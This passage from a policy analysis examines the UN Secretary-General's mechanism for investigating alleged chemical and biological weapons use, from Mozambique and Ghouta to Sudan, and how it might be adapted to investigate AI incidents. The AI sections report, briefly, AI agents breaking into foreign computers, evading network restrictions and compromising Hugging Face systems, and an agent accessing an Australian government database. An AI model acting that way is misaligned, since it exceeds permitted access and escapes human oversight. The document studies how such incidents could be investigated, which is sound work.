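After the Iran-Iraq war, the mechanism's next two cases rested on much weaker evidence. In January 1992, government soldiers in Mozambique reported that something had exploded above them during an attack on a rebel base. They complained of heat, thirst and confusion, and several died. UN experts arrived about two months later. They thought a chemical that affects the nervous system could have caused the symptoms, but so could severe heat stress. Without a chemical trace, the experts could not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

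The case shows why the guidelines allow the Secretary-General to refuse an investigation that comes too late. An earlier visit might have found residue, if there was any. Finding no trace two months later could not show whether the rebels were responsible.

In the same year, Azerbaijan accused Armenian forces of chemical attacks and invited the UN to investigate. A team visited Azerbaijan in July and reported that nobody had shown it evidence of chemical weapons use. This did not prove that Armenian forces were innocent, but it was useful to establish that Azerbaijan had failed to support its claim.

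The mechanism then went unused for more than 20 years. The OPCW took over most chemical cases, but Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its civil war began, so allegations there went to the Secretary-General.

### Five months of negotiation over Syria

On 19 March 2013 an attack killed soldiers and civilians at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The Syrian government blamed rebels and asked the UN to investigate. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced an investigation on 21 March and soon chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, to lead it. Until then the UN had acted about as quickly as the guidelines recommend.

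France and the United Kingdom then asked Ban to investigate other alleged attacks, which they attributed to the Syrian government. Ban wanted the team to have access to those sites too, but Syria wanted it to visit only Khan al-Assal. An advance party waited in Cyprus in April while the UN and Syria negotiated. In late July, Sellström and the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, went to Damascus and reached an agreement for the team to visit three sites. The team arrived on 18 August, 152 days after the attack at Khan al-Assal.

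The Syrian government had requested the investigation itself but still delayed it for months by continuing to discuss the terms. This let it avoid rejecting the team outright, which would have looked bad.

Early on 21 August, three days after the team arrived, rockets carrying a nerve agent hit the rebel-held suburbs of Ghouta and killed hundreds of people. The investigators were in a hotel a few miles away but could not go straight to the site. Ban sent Kane back to Damascus, and on 25 August Syria agreed to admit the team and observe a daily ceasefire. By then the United States was threatening air strikes, which probably made refusal seem riskier.

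Snipers fired on the investigators' convoy the next day, but the team reached the suburb of Moadamiyah, where it had only two hours. On 28 and 29 August it visited Zamalka and Ein Tarma, with only five and a half hours for both. During these visits the team examined rockets and impact points, collected 30 soil and other environmental samples, and interviewed more than 50 survivors and medical workers. It also took blood, urine or hair from 34 patients with symptoms.

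The team left Syria on 31 August. Laboratories found signs of sarin in about 85% of the blood samples, and most of the environmental samples also confirmed its use. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, Ban gave the Security Council the team's report, which found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin.

The contrast with Khan al-Assal is striking.

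| | Khan al-Assal | Ghouta |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 19 March 2013 | 21 August 2013 |
| Team in the country | After 152 days | Already there |
| First visit to the site | Never | After 5 days |
| Report with the team's finding | 12 December, after 268 days | 16 September, after 26 days |
| Conclusion | Credible information supported the allegation, but the team could not verify it independently | Clear and convincing evidence of sarin |

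Fighting kept the team from reaching Khan al-Assal, so it had no samples of its own and no direct evidence of how the chemical had been delivered. Its final report, in December, covered seven of the 16 allegations that governments had made. Besides Ghouta and Khan al-Assal, the team found signs of probable small-scale use in three places and could not corroborate the allegations in the other two.

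The investigators reported 26 days after the attack, and the mechanism is sometimes admired for that speed. They did work very fast, but they were also very lucky to be in Damascus already. If the negotiations over access had lasted another month, they would have been abroad when the rockets fell, and Syria could have bargained over a new visit while the evidence deteriorated. It also helped that the weapon was sarin rather than chlorine.

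The OPCW's help also sped up the investigation. Most of the investigators came from its staff, and others from the World Health Organization. They had trained on the same equipment and knew the laboratories. The most impressive investigation under the mechanism thus depended heavily on a treaty agency, so it is poor evidence that a team drawn from the roster alone could do as well.

### Why the team could not name a culprit

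Ban limited the mission to establishing whether chemical weapons had been used. The team could not report who had used them, even if the evidence made it obvious.

The guidelines did not impose this restriction. They recommend that a team report any information it finds about the possible origin of the weapons, and that laboratories report impurities that might identify the source. Resolution 42/37 C asks the Secretary-General to "ascertain the facts of the matter", which could include who fired a rocket. The 1986 team had named Iraq as the user of chemical weapons.

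Ban probably restricted the mission for political reasons. His team needed permission from the Syrian government, which was itself a suspect, and Syria's ally Russia was insisting on a narrow technical investigation. The government might never have admitted a mission that could accuse it. The restriction made consent easier to obtain, though still difficult.

Others still drew conclusions about responsibility from the report, which gave the direction from which some of the rockets had come. Human Rights Watch plotted two of these directions on a map and found that the lines crossed at a Republican Guard base about nine kilometres away. Other analysts calculated that the larger type of rocket could not fly nearly that far. In December Sellström accepted about two kilometres as a fair estimate of its range.

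This correction did not clear the government, whose forces could have fired from somewhere closer. Other evidence also pointed to the government, including the type of rocket, which matched some of those found in Syria in 2026. But the episode shows a disadvantage of barring investigators from saying who was responsible. Outsiders with less information assigned blame instead, and when they made a mistake, defenders of the accused could use it to cast doubt on sound findings.

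Russia called the September report one-sided even though it did not say who was responsible. The investigators had noted that other people had visited the sites before them and might have moved evidence. A government determined to reject an investigation's findings can do so even when the report leaves out attribution.

On 14 September, before the report came out, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The report therefore did not determine that plan, but it gave other governments an independent basis for supporting it, whatever they thought of American intelligence.

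### Sudan in 2026

The latest test involves the war in Sudan between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, which began in April 2023. In 2025, the United States announced its conclusion that the army had used chemical weapons in 2024. Much attention has focused on an attack that year on the al-Jaili oil refinery. *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (Harding, 2026) reports that former investigators consider the case "very strong" but circumstantial.

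Sudan denies the allegations. Its ambassador to the UN said in June that nobody had presented evidence for them, according to allAfrica's *Sudan's UN Envoy Refutes Allegations of Chemical Weapons Use* (2026). A month later, the government said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and that its national committee was not a substitute for an international investigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

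*UN ready to investigate use of chemical weapons in Sudan civil war* (Harisi, 2026) reported that the UN was prepared to investigate in September. UN officials returned to the allegations in October after the United States renewed them, according to *Sudanese Army Faces New UN Scrutiny Over Chemical Weapon Allegations* (Global Arab Network, 2026). It remains unclear whether any member state has sent the Secretary-General the formal report that starts an investigation. Neither an offer to investigate nor an accusation in a speech or press release counts as such a report.

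Sudan belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so by UNODA's account the OPCW is primarily responsible for the case. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the OPCW's Executive Council was examining the allegations in late November. Sudan won a seat on that Council in 2024. On 24 November the organisation's members approved a new group of African states that excludes Sudan, but the change takes effect only in May 2027. Until then, Sudan can take part in the work of the body considering the accusations against it.

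This arrangement is a reason to prefer the Secretary-General, who does not have to consult a council on which the accused state sits. However, having two overlapping routes also makes it easier for governments to use neither. An accuser can wait for the OPCW, while UN officials wait for a request. Sudan gives up little by offering to cooperate in the meantime.

The refinery attack happened about two years ago, and traces of chlorine, the suspected agent, were already hard to interpret at Douma. If a state formally requested an investigation now, the Secretary-General could reasonably ask whether a visit would still establish anything. Munitions, hospital records and witnesses might be more informative than soil, but investigators would have to confirm where the munitions had been since 2024.

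### The dispute over reviewing the guidelines

On 20 October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other states called on Secretary-General António Guterres to review the 1989 guidelines. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) lists the signatories, who include Iran, Belarus, Venezuela and Kazakhstan. Every signatory except Algeria had made almost the same request in the *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025).

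The argument for updating the guidelines is that science has advanced since 1990 and new threats have emerged, such as chemical and biological terrorism. Only some technical appendices have been updated, in 2007. The 2025 statement also cites paragraph 103 of the guidelines, under which the Secretary-General should periodically review them with his expert consultants, considering changes proposed by member states.

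These points are reasonable. The guidelines still treat the Chemical Weapons Convention as a future treaty. In resolution 42/37 C, the General Assembly recognised that the UN would need to review the arrangements for chemical investigations once such a treaty existed. This is arguably a better reason to revise the guidelines than the statement's general reference to scientific progress.

Supporters of the mechanism, particularly Western governments, reply that it works as it is and that a review could weaken it. They want to preserve the Secretary-General's freedom to start an investigation without permission from the Security Council or a committee of states. If governments negotiated over the text, some might try to take that freedom away. Supporters would rather spend the effort on training, laboratory tests and a better roster.

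They can also point to paragraph 104 of the guidelines, which allows the Secretary-General to approve updates to the appendices. The appendices hold most of the detail on equipment, sampling and expertise, so new methods of identifying a virus, for example, can be added without governments reopening the rules on who may start an investigation. Paragraph 103 provides for sending revised guidelines to the General Assembly "upon its request". The 2007 update followed an Assembly resolution, whereas the 18 states are asking Guterres to act without a new one.

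In 2020 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee rejected a draft resolution on the mechanism from Russia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2020). The committee rejected another draft in 2021, from Russia, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe, according to a second UN record. China was among the additional sponsors.

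Russia's long campaign against the OPCW's findings on Syria gives supporters some reason to be suspicious, but it would be unfair to assume that all 18 governments want to disable the mechanism. According to *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), China has nominated experts and laboratories to the roster and led laboratory proficiency tests in 2022 and 2024. A state that only wanted to obstruct investigations would have less reason to do this work, though taking part also gives China influence over how the mechanism develops.

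A review could set a deadline for the final report, clarify the division of work with the OPCW and settle when a team may say who was responsible. It could not give investigators a right of entry, the lack of which kept them out of Syria for five months, because neither the Secretary-General nor the General Assembly can oblige a state to admit them. States would have to accept that duty in a treaty, or the Security Council would have to impose it, which any permanent member could veto.

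## A UN mechanism for AI disputes: what could be copied and what could not

The General Assembly could create an AI version of the Secretary-General's Mechanism even if the United States or China objected. The trigger would be easy to copy, but the roster would be harder. The laboratories would have to work differently, and AI has no equivalent of the Geneva Protocol.

Nobody has tried such a mechanism for AI, so any account of how its parts would work is inferred from the chemical and biological precedent. The evidence on the UN's AI bodies and on American and Chinese views, however, concerns AI directly.

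### A rule to investigate against

When Iran complained about Iraqi gas attacks in 1983, both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol, which prohibited such attacks, so the UN's experts only had to investigate the facts. No comparable rule forbids a training run of any size. An accuser could give the Secretary-General a detailed description of a suspicious data centre and still be unable to name a rule its owner had broken.

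International law covers some misuse of AI. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons by any method, so a member that designed one with an AI model would violate it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a specific agreement against using AI to develop these weapons at a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

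The closest rule for AI agents that break into foreign computers is voluntary. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts with information technology, and the General Assembly asked states to be guided by the group's report. Because the rule covers only what a state knowingly allows, a government could say that a private laboratory had lost control of its agent and told nobody. Investigators would then have to find out when officials learned of it.

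The Assembly could instead authorise investigations of serious harm, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Air accident investigators work this way, looking for the cause of a crash to prevent another. This mandate seems the most realistic one for AI, partly because a government would risk less by cooperating. But refusing would also be easier, since a refusal would not suggest that the government was hiding a violation.

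### The mandate and the trigger

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. A resolution on international peace and security needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so 129 would be enough even if all 193 members voted. Interest in AI is wide. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

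The United States has already failed once to stop the General Assembly from acting on AI. It called a new scientific panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and requested a recorded vote on its members, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

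Money and political backing would be harder to get. An AI mechanism that the United States opposed would lose a likely donor, and the United States could veto a Security Council endorsement like the one the existing mechanism received in 1988.

The Assembly could copy the trigger almost word for word, so that any member state could report an incident. The difficulty would be the number of reports. Chemical attacks are rare, but if each UN member reported one AI incident a year, the Secretary-General would receive nearly four reports a week, and the present mechanism has a support team of five.

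An AI version would therefore need a threshold. At the September meeting, Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the new panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify them, according to Xinhua. One workable threshold might be that an AI system enters computers in another country without permission and either disrupts an essential service or keeps running after its operator tries to stop it.

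The accuser would also have to send supporting information. After a break-in, the victim could list which machines were affected and when, and supply the files the agent left behind. A state that suspected a hidden training run would have mainly satellite images and intelligence reports. It might not want to show UN officials these, because they would reveal what its satellites and informants can see.

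### Who would be on the roster

The existing roster took decades to build. The United Nations recorded in 1989 that only 21 states had replied to the first request for experts and laboratories in 1988.

Independent AI experts would be especially hard to find if the UN adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections, which excludes nationals of both the accuser and the accused. In a dispute between the United States and China, the rule would exclude most of the people who understood the evidence best. Without the rule, the accused could say that its competitors were investigating it.

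The UN met a milder version of this problem when it chose its scientific panel. The Inquirer reported that it had more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Even so, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The panel only reviews research, and an accused state would examine investigators' backgrounds much more aggressively.

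The problem is smaller for cross-border incidents, because most of the work is ordinary computer forensics. More than 100 countries have national computer emergency teams, whose staff investigate break-ins for a living. Governments could nominate these investigators, and the Secretary-General could assemble a competent team from the nominees without any Americans or Chinese.

The 1989 guidelines let team members consult outside specialists if the Secretary-General authorises it and the consultation doesn't endanger confidential information. This rule would be useful for questions about frontier models. For example, a team investigating an AI dispute could ask an engineer at a leading company whether a gap in a training log was normal, without letting the engineer into the site or revealing whose log it was.

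Keeping the roster current would take more work for AI than it does now. UNODA asks all member states every year for new or updated nominations and tells them which skills it needs most. AI skills go out of date faster than a microbiologist's sampling skills, and an engineer who left the field five years ago may not recognise today's software. Nominations for AI could lapse after two years unless the expert passed a practical test on recent systems. With 100 experts, this would mean about 50 tests a year, slightly more than the 42 places on UNODA's last three courses of 2025. This would be manageable if donors paid for it.

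### What a designated laboratory would test

After a cross-border incident, a laboratory would receive copies of the victim's disks and network logs. It would check whether anyone had altered them and look for signs that a person had directed the agent's individual steps. It would then try to identify the model behind the agent by giving the suspected model the same task many times on an isolated computer and comparing its behaviour with the record. This would produce a probability rather than a firm identification, because different models can behave alike and developers often update their models.

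In a dispute over a training run, the laboratory would start from the saved copies of the model. It could repeat a short stretch of training from one copy, using the declared data and settings, and compare the result with a later copy. A close match would support the operator's account of that stretch, but the laboratory would need many such checks to support the account of the whole run.

Laboratories would have to prove their competence before a dispute. Germany's Robert Koch Institute runs exercises for this purpose under the existing mechanism, and UNODA listed shipments of toxins for June 2026 and of bacteria and viruses for November. An AI exercise would be cheaper, because files cost almost nothing to send. The organisers could send every laboratory 20 sets of logs, five of them altered, and publish which laboratories found the changes.

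Handing over the real evidence would be much harder in an AI dispute than in a chemical weapons case. A sarin sample contains no trade secrets, so the UN can divide it among several laboratories abroad. A trained model may be its developer's most valuable property, and each laboratory that received a copy could leak it. Laboratory staff would probably have to work in a closed room in the accused state, on computers that both sides had checked. That would give the accused state more opportunity to interfere, a risk that is reduced under the chemical rules because samples are taken out of the country.

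The UN and the laboratories could settle some of this beforehand. At a workshop in September 2025, the Robert Koch Institute and the US State Department helped develop a handbook and a draft template for agreements between the UN and a laboratory. A template for AI disputes would also need terms on who may keep a copy of the evidence and when they must delete it.

### How much to publish

The Secretary-General gives findings on chemical weapons to all UN members. Sharing a full AI report as widely could be harmful, because a precise account of how an agent escaped its restrictions would help others repeat the escape. The UN could instead publish the findings and the investigators' confidence in each, and keep the technical details in a restricted annex.

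This would weaken one of the mechanism's strengths, because outside experts could not check the reasoning the way they did after Ghouta. Most governments would have to trust the few that could read the annex. A delay might work better for software flaws, since the UN could release the details once companies had fixed the flaws.

### Incidents abroad and secrets at home

The existing mechanism covers only the use of weapons, not their development, and this limit matters for evidence as well as for law. A chemical attack leaves victims, fragments and traces at the site, often on the territory of a government that wants an investigation. Development takes place inside a guarded building, and the owner may want to prevent an investigation.

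An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers is closer to a chemical attack in this respect. Much of the evidence ends up outside the accused state:

| Evidence of a cross-border AI incident | Who holds it | Does the team need the accused state's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and disks of the attacked computers | The victim | No |
| Files and messages the agent left there | The victim | No |
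| Internet traffic records | Network companies, often in third countries | No, if the companies are elsewhere |
| Records of rented servers and payments | Cloud companies and banks | Only if they are in the accused state |
| The agent's instructions and full record of actions | The developer | Yes |
| Testimony on when managers and officials knew | The developer's staff and the government | Yes, except from people who have left the country |

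According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. If a UN mechanism for AI disputes had existed, Australia could have invited a UN team to examine Australia's servers without asking the United States. The team could have established what the agent opened and copied, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agent did so and whether anyone at the company had noticed.

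Delay would also do less damage than it did in Syria. A victim can copy its disks within hours and keep the copies for months, whereas traces in blood and soil disappear. The team could arrive late and still get good evidence from the victim, though the developer might have deleted its own records by then.

The victim's control of this evidence is also the main weakness. The victim could edit its logs before the team arrived, and the accused would raise that possibility, as Russia and Syria did with samples from opposition groups. Investigators would need to compare the logs with records from network companies that had no stake in the dispute. An attacker could also route traffic through several countries or imitate another developer's agent. Some victims would not want foreign investigators to see how poorly they had protected their computers.

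A hidden training run has no victim who can invite investigators. In the test case, B would have to let them into the data centre, and no UN rule obliges it to. If B refused, investigators could only look for evidence elsewhere, by questioning chip sellers, shipping companies and former employees abroad. They might prove that B's company had the chips, but they would rarely find out what it had trained.

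A UN mechanism would therefore suit cross-border incidents much better than hidden training runs. Even for incidents, it could establish what happened to the victim more reliably than who was responsible.

### The UN's AI bodies

The UN already has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly established without a vote in August 2025 (resolution 79/325). Neither has a mandate to investigate a state.

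The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Under the resolution, they are to summarise and analyse existing research in one report a year, and may add shorter briefs. Their reports can inform policy but not prescribe it. The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

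In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to fact-finding with a brief on OpenAI agents that had bypassed network restrictions and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* cites the two companies' disclosures, an outside investigation by the AI research organisation METR, and wider research as its sources. It appeared fairly quickly, about two months after the incident. But the resolution doesn't let the Panel demand documents or enter a building, so the Panel could not have investigated in METR's place if the companies had refused to cooperate.

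The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does have one advantage over the Secretary-General's teams. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's findings need no UN approval, and the UN staff who support it don't direct its work. By contrast, Ban Ki-moon decided that his investigators in Syria could not say who was responsible.

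The brief drew criticism despite its independence. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned why the Panel chose this case and objected that it treated the breach mainly as a failure to align the models rather than a failure of corporate oversight. They have a point, since the choice of questions affects who looks responsible. An investigative mandate should set the questions in advance, including what the company's managers knew.

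The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and civil society discuss cooperation and share lessons. Two co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue could not run an investigation, but it could help define what counts as an AI incident. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting in New York must consult governments on common priorities for international AI governance, and agreeing on a definition would be a sensible priority to propose.

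The Panel and the Dialogue also have to stay out of military affairs. A June 2025 UN draft (UN, 2025) used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The UN's July draft applied the limit directly to both bodies, and the Assembly kept it. A similar limit on investigators would make them easy to obstruct, because an accused government could call its data centre military, as North Korea did with its two suspected waste sites in 1993. The UN discusses military AI separately, in informal exchanges like the one in June 2026 that Fudan University (2026) describes.

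The Assembly can reconsider both mandates at its session that begins in September 2027. Adding fact-finding to the Panel's work would probably be a mistake, because the Panel needs information from companies and governments for its scientific reports, and they would share less with a body that might later investigate them. UNODA would be a better host because it already runs a roster and trains investigators. The Panel could advise UNODA on methods and laboratory tests.

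### What Washington and Beijing say

The United States has consistently opposed global governance of AI. Kratsios said in February 2026 that the country "totally" rejected it, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Lovelace, another American representative, told the UN that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reports.

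Kratsios went further at the Security Council in September, rejecting any attempt to build a "globalist" system for controlling super intelligence, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as saying that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links this position to a policy of spreading American technology and standards abroad, and to doubts that AI poses existential risks.

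A fact-finding team would not regulate anyone, so these statements don't strictly rule one out. The United States has also supported the chemical and biological mechanism. In December 2025 the State Department backed a workshop on how the mechanism's investigators could work in "nonpermissive" environments. But Lovelace's concern about authoritarian influence would apply at least as strongly to a UN team in an American data centre, so Washington would probably refuse to admit one.

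China sounds more welcoming. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), its deputy foreign minister called the Panel and the Dialogue important platforms for building consensus. In April 2026 its envoy in Vienna, Li Song, supported the UN as the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). Xinhua reports that Fu Cong, its ambassador in New York, repeated this at the Security Council and called for a global framework with broad consensus. He also promoted WAICO, a Chinese-backed organisation with no investigative role.

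A state can support the UN as a forum without admitting its investigators. A framework that depends on broad consensus would give China a good chance of keeping out inspections it disliked. China has also joined Russia in seeking a review of the guidelines that let the Secretary-General start investigations on his own authority. Russia was more explicit about AI in September, when, according to Xinhua, its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on controls at the national level.

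An AI mechanism would therefore probably have to begin with incidents in countries that wanted an investigation. Countries could take a first step without a new mandate by nominating AI forensics specialists for the existing roster. Those specialists could work only on chemical and biological cases, for example if attackers had used an AI model to design a pathogen. But the UN could train and test them now, so that they would be available if the Assembly later extended the mandate to AI incidents.

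## Expert panels created for a single dispute

States without a treaty agency or UN mechanism for AI could still appoint experts after a dispute begins. Who creates such an ad hoc panel largely determines what it can do, because the creator sets its powers and usually decides when it ends. The evidence comes from chemical and biological weapons cases and the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Nobody has published a full proposal for an AI panel, so any design has to borrow from these precedents.

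| Body | Creator | Time to set up | Access | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, Syria | Security Council, 2015 | 98 days | Damascus and an airbase, but no attack site | Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017 |
| Panel of Experts, North Korea | Security Council, 2009 | About two months | Other countries, with their consent | Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024 |
| Consultative meetings on Cuba and Ukraine | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, 1997 and 2022 | About eight weeks each | None | Ended without an agreed finding |
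| Syria evidence mechanism | General Assembly, 2016 | Over six months to appoint a head | None until Assad fell | Still at work when he fell in 2024 |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | 11 governments, 2024 | About four months to its first committee meeting | None in North Korea | Published its third report in September 2026 |

### The Security Council's panel on Syria

By 2015 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had concluded that Syrian villages were being attacked with chlorine, but it had no mandate to assign responsibility. On 7 August that year the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) for one year to identify those responsible. The JIM could investigate only incidents in which the Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used.

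The panel took 98 days to start, even though every member of the Council wanted it. The Council authorised its terms of reference on 10 September, the Secretary-General appointed three leaders on 24 September, and full operations began on 13 November, according to Ban's *Letter dated 9 November 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015). The JIM also needed an agreement with Syria about working in the country, which it signed on 11 December.

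Resolution 2235 obliged Syria to give the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) access to any place, person or material it had good reason to examine. The JIM's *Third report* (2016) acknowledges that in practice the mechanism could not compel anyone to hand over documents. The JIM asked 28 governments for information, visited 11 of them, and regretted that some countries in the region had not contributed more. Fighting prevented it from visiting the sites of the attacks.

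The JIM had only about two dozen staff, so it hired forensic and defence institutes to authenticate videos and study munitions. For the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, it also used laboratories that the OPCW had already approved. They compared the sarin with a precursor from the stockpile that Syria had given up in 2014, and found that the attackers had most likely used material from that stockpile. A panel on AI would have no comparable archive unless an agreement had required companies to keep one.

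Its leaders decided not to visit Khan Shaykhun. The *Seventh report* (2017) explains that someone had disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete, and that a terrorist group held the town. Investigators did visit Sha'irat, the airbase from which the United States believed the aircraft had taken off, but only in October, six months after the attack.

The JIM assigned responsibility for six of the 11 attacks it investigated, according to Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*. It blamed the Syrian government for four and Islamic State for two. In the Khan Shaykhun case, it examined eight scenarios, including one in which someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). It also disclosed that hospitals had recorded dozens of patients before the attack, which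 it could not explain. The disclosure was honest, but the government's defenders could quote it to challenge the JIM's findings.

The ad hoc panel issued its finding on Khan Shaykhun 205 days after the sarin attack. The OPCW's own attribution team, which took over this work in 2019, did not report until April 2020 on attacks at nearby Ltamenah that took place a few days before the one at Khan Shaykhun. The panel was much faster mainly because it already existed at the time of the attack.

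### How the Syria panel ended

The Council renewed the JIM in November 2016, but so late that many experienced staff had already left. Uruguay's representative later said that the JIM had been unable to work for six months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

The next renewal came to a vote on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due. Russia proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read the report first, and vetoed the renewal when the Council refused. Russia's supporters had a reasonable argument, since a government might want to see investigators' work before extending their contracts. But the delay would also have made the investigators' jobs depend on what they wrote about Russia's ally.

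The JIM blamed Syria, Russia's ally. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the JIM's mandate, which had 11 votes, while the text Russia preferred got only four. The next day Russia vetoed a 30-day extension proposed by Japan, and the JIM had to stop work, as Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Sweden had told the Council in October that about 60 allegations were still outstanding.

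The vetoes came too late to suppress the finding on Khan Shaykhun, but they prevented the JIM from investigating any later attack. Russia could also stop the Council from acting on the findings. In February 2017 it had joined China in vetoing sanctions based on the JIM's earlier reports.

### Fifteen years of watching North Korea

The Council's panel on North Korea lasted much longer. The Council created it in June 2009, after the country's second nuclear test, to help a sanctions committee find out who was breaking the rules. It had seven experts at first and eight from 2013 (UN Security Council, 2018). In 2018 the experts included a French missile specialist, a British expert on air transport and a Russian expert on customs and export controls (Security Council Report, *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*). The panel relied mostly on commercial records, visits to third countries and information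 from governments, and published 20 reports.

Russia and China had nationals on the panel and could block decisions in the committee above it. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes how they used this position to keep some violations by their own companies out of public UN reports. It also cites the opposite view, that their objections "made the final consensus more powerful". Both views can be true, because a Chinese expert might remove a paragraph about a Chinese bank, but Beijing would then find it hard to dismiss the paragraphs the expert had accepted.

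On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's annual renewal. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia claimed that the panel had stopped fulfilling its obligations, according to Security Council Report (2024). Russia also wanted the Council to set a time limit on the sanctions themselves.

MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the group of governments that replaced the panel, gives a different motive. It says Russia wanted to avoid scrutiny of North Korean arms shipments to Russia, which the panel had begun investigating. These governments are Russia's opponents, but the timing supports their account. In the panel's last month, three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv, and reportedly identified it as North Korean.

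The panel lasted 15 years while its main target had no veto, and ended soon after it began to investigate a state that had one. A Council panel on AI would face this problem from the start in any dispute between the United States and China, since both have vetoes. It could work in a dispute over a third country's data centre if both powers wanted to know what was inside. Even then, the mandate should run until the final report, without a renewal vote.

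### Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention

Members of a treaty can also examine a complaint among themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but Article V requires its members to consult one another about problems. Members later adopted rules that let any of them call a formal meeting, and two have done so.

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke so that a passing airliner could see the plane. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva for three days in August under a British diplomat, Ian Soutar, who then collected comments from governments. In December he reported that a definite conclusion was impossible because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

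In June 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia called the second meeting. It alleged that Ukraine and the United States were running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American funding. Both governments said the laboratories worked on public health. Delegations discussed the documents for a week in September and could not agree whether the answers had resolved Russia's questions.

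Set-up took about eight weeks, which was reasonably fast for a conference, and governments could bring their own scientists. But neither meeting had an independent team to collect samples or interview anyone. Both needed consensus to reach a conclusion, so the accused had as much control over the result as the accuser.

Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, which lets a member complain to the Security Council. Russia's draft resolution proposed a commission of all 15 Council members that would report within about four weeks. On 2 November 2022, only China joined Russia in voting for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and ten members abstained.

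Russia was seven votes short of the nine required to create the commission, so the United States didn't need to use its veto. The failed vote is therefore only partly an example of great powers blocking an inquiry, though it is sometimes treated as one. Most members were not persuaded that the accusation deserved an investigation, or at least not this one, which would have seated the accuser and the main accused on the commission. A threshold of this kind can protect states from weak accusations as well as guilty states from strong ones.

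An AI agreement would almost certainly have a consultation clause, since governments accept such clauses easily. Consultation could clear up a misunderstanding about a declaration. But if the members disputed what had happened inside a data centre, they would need a rule letting a majority of them, or a neutral official, appoint investigators.

### Evidence gathering without the Security Council

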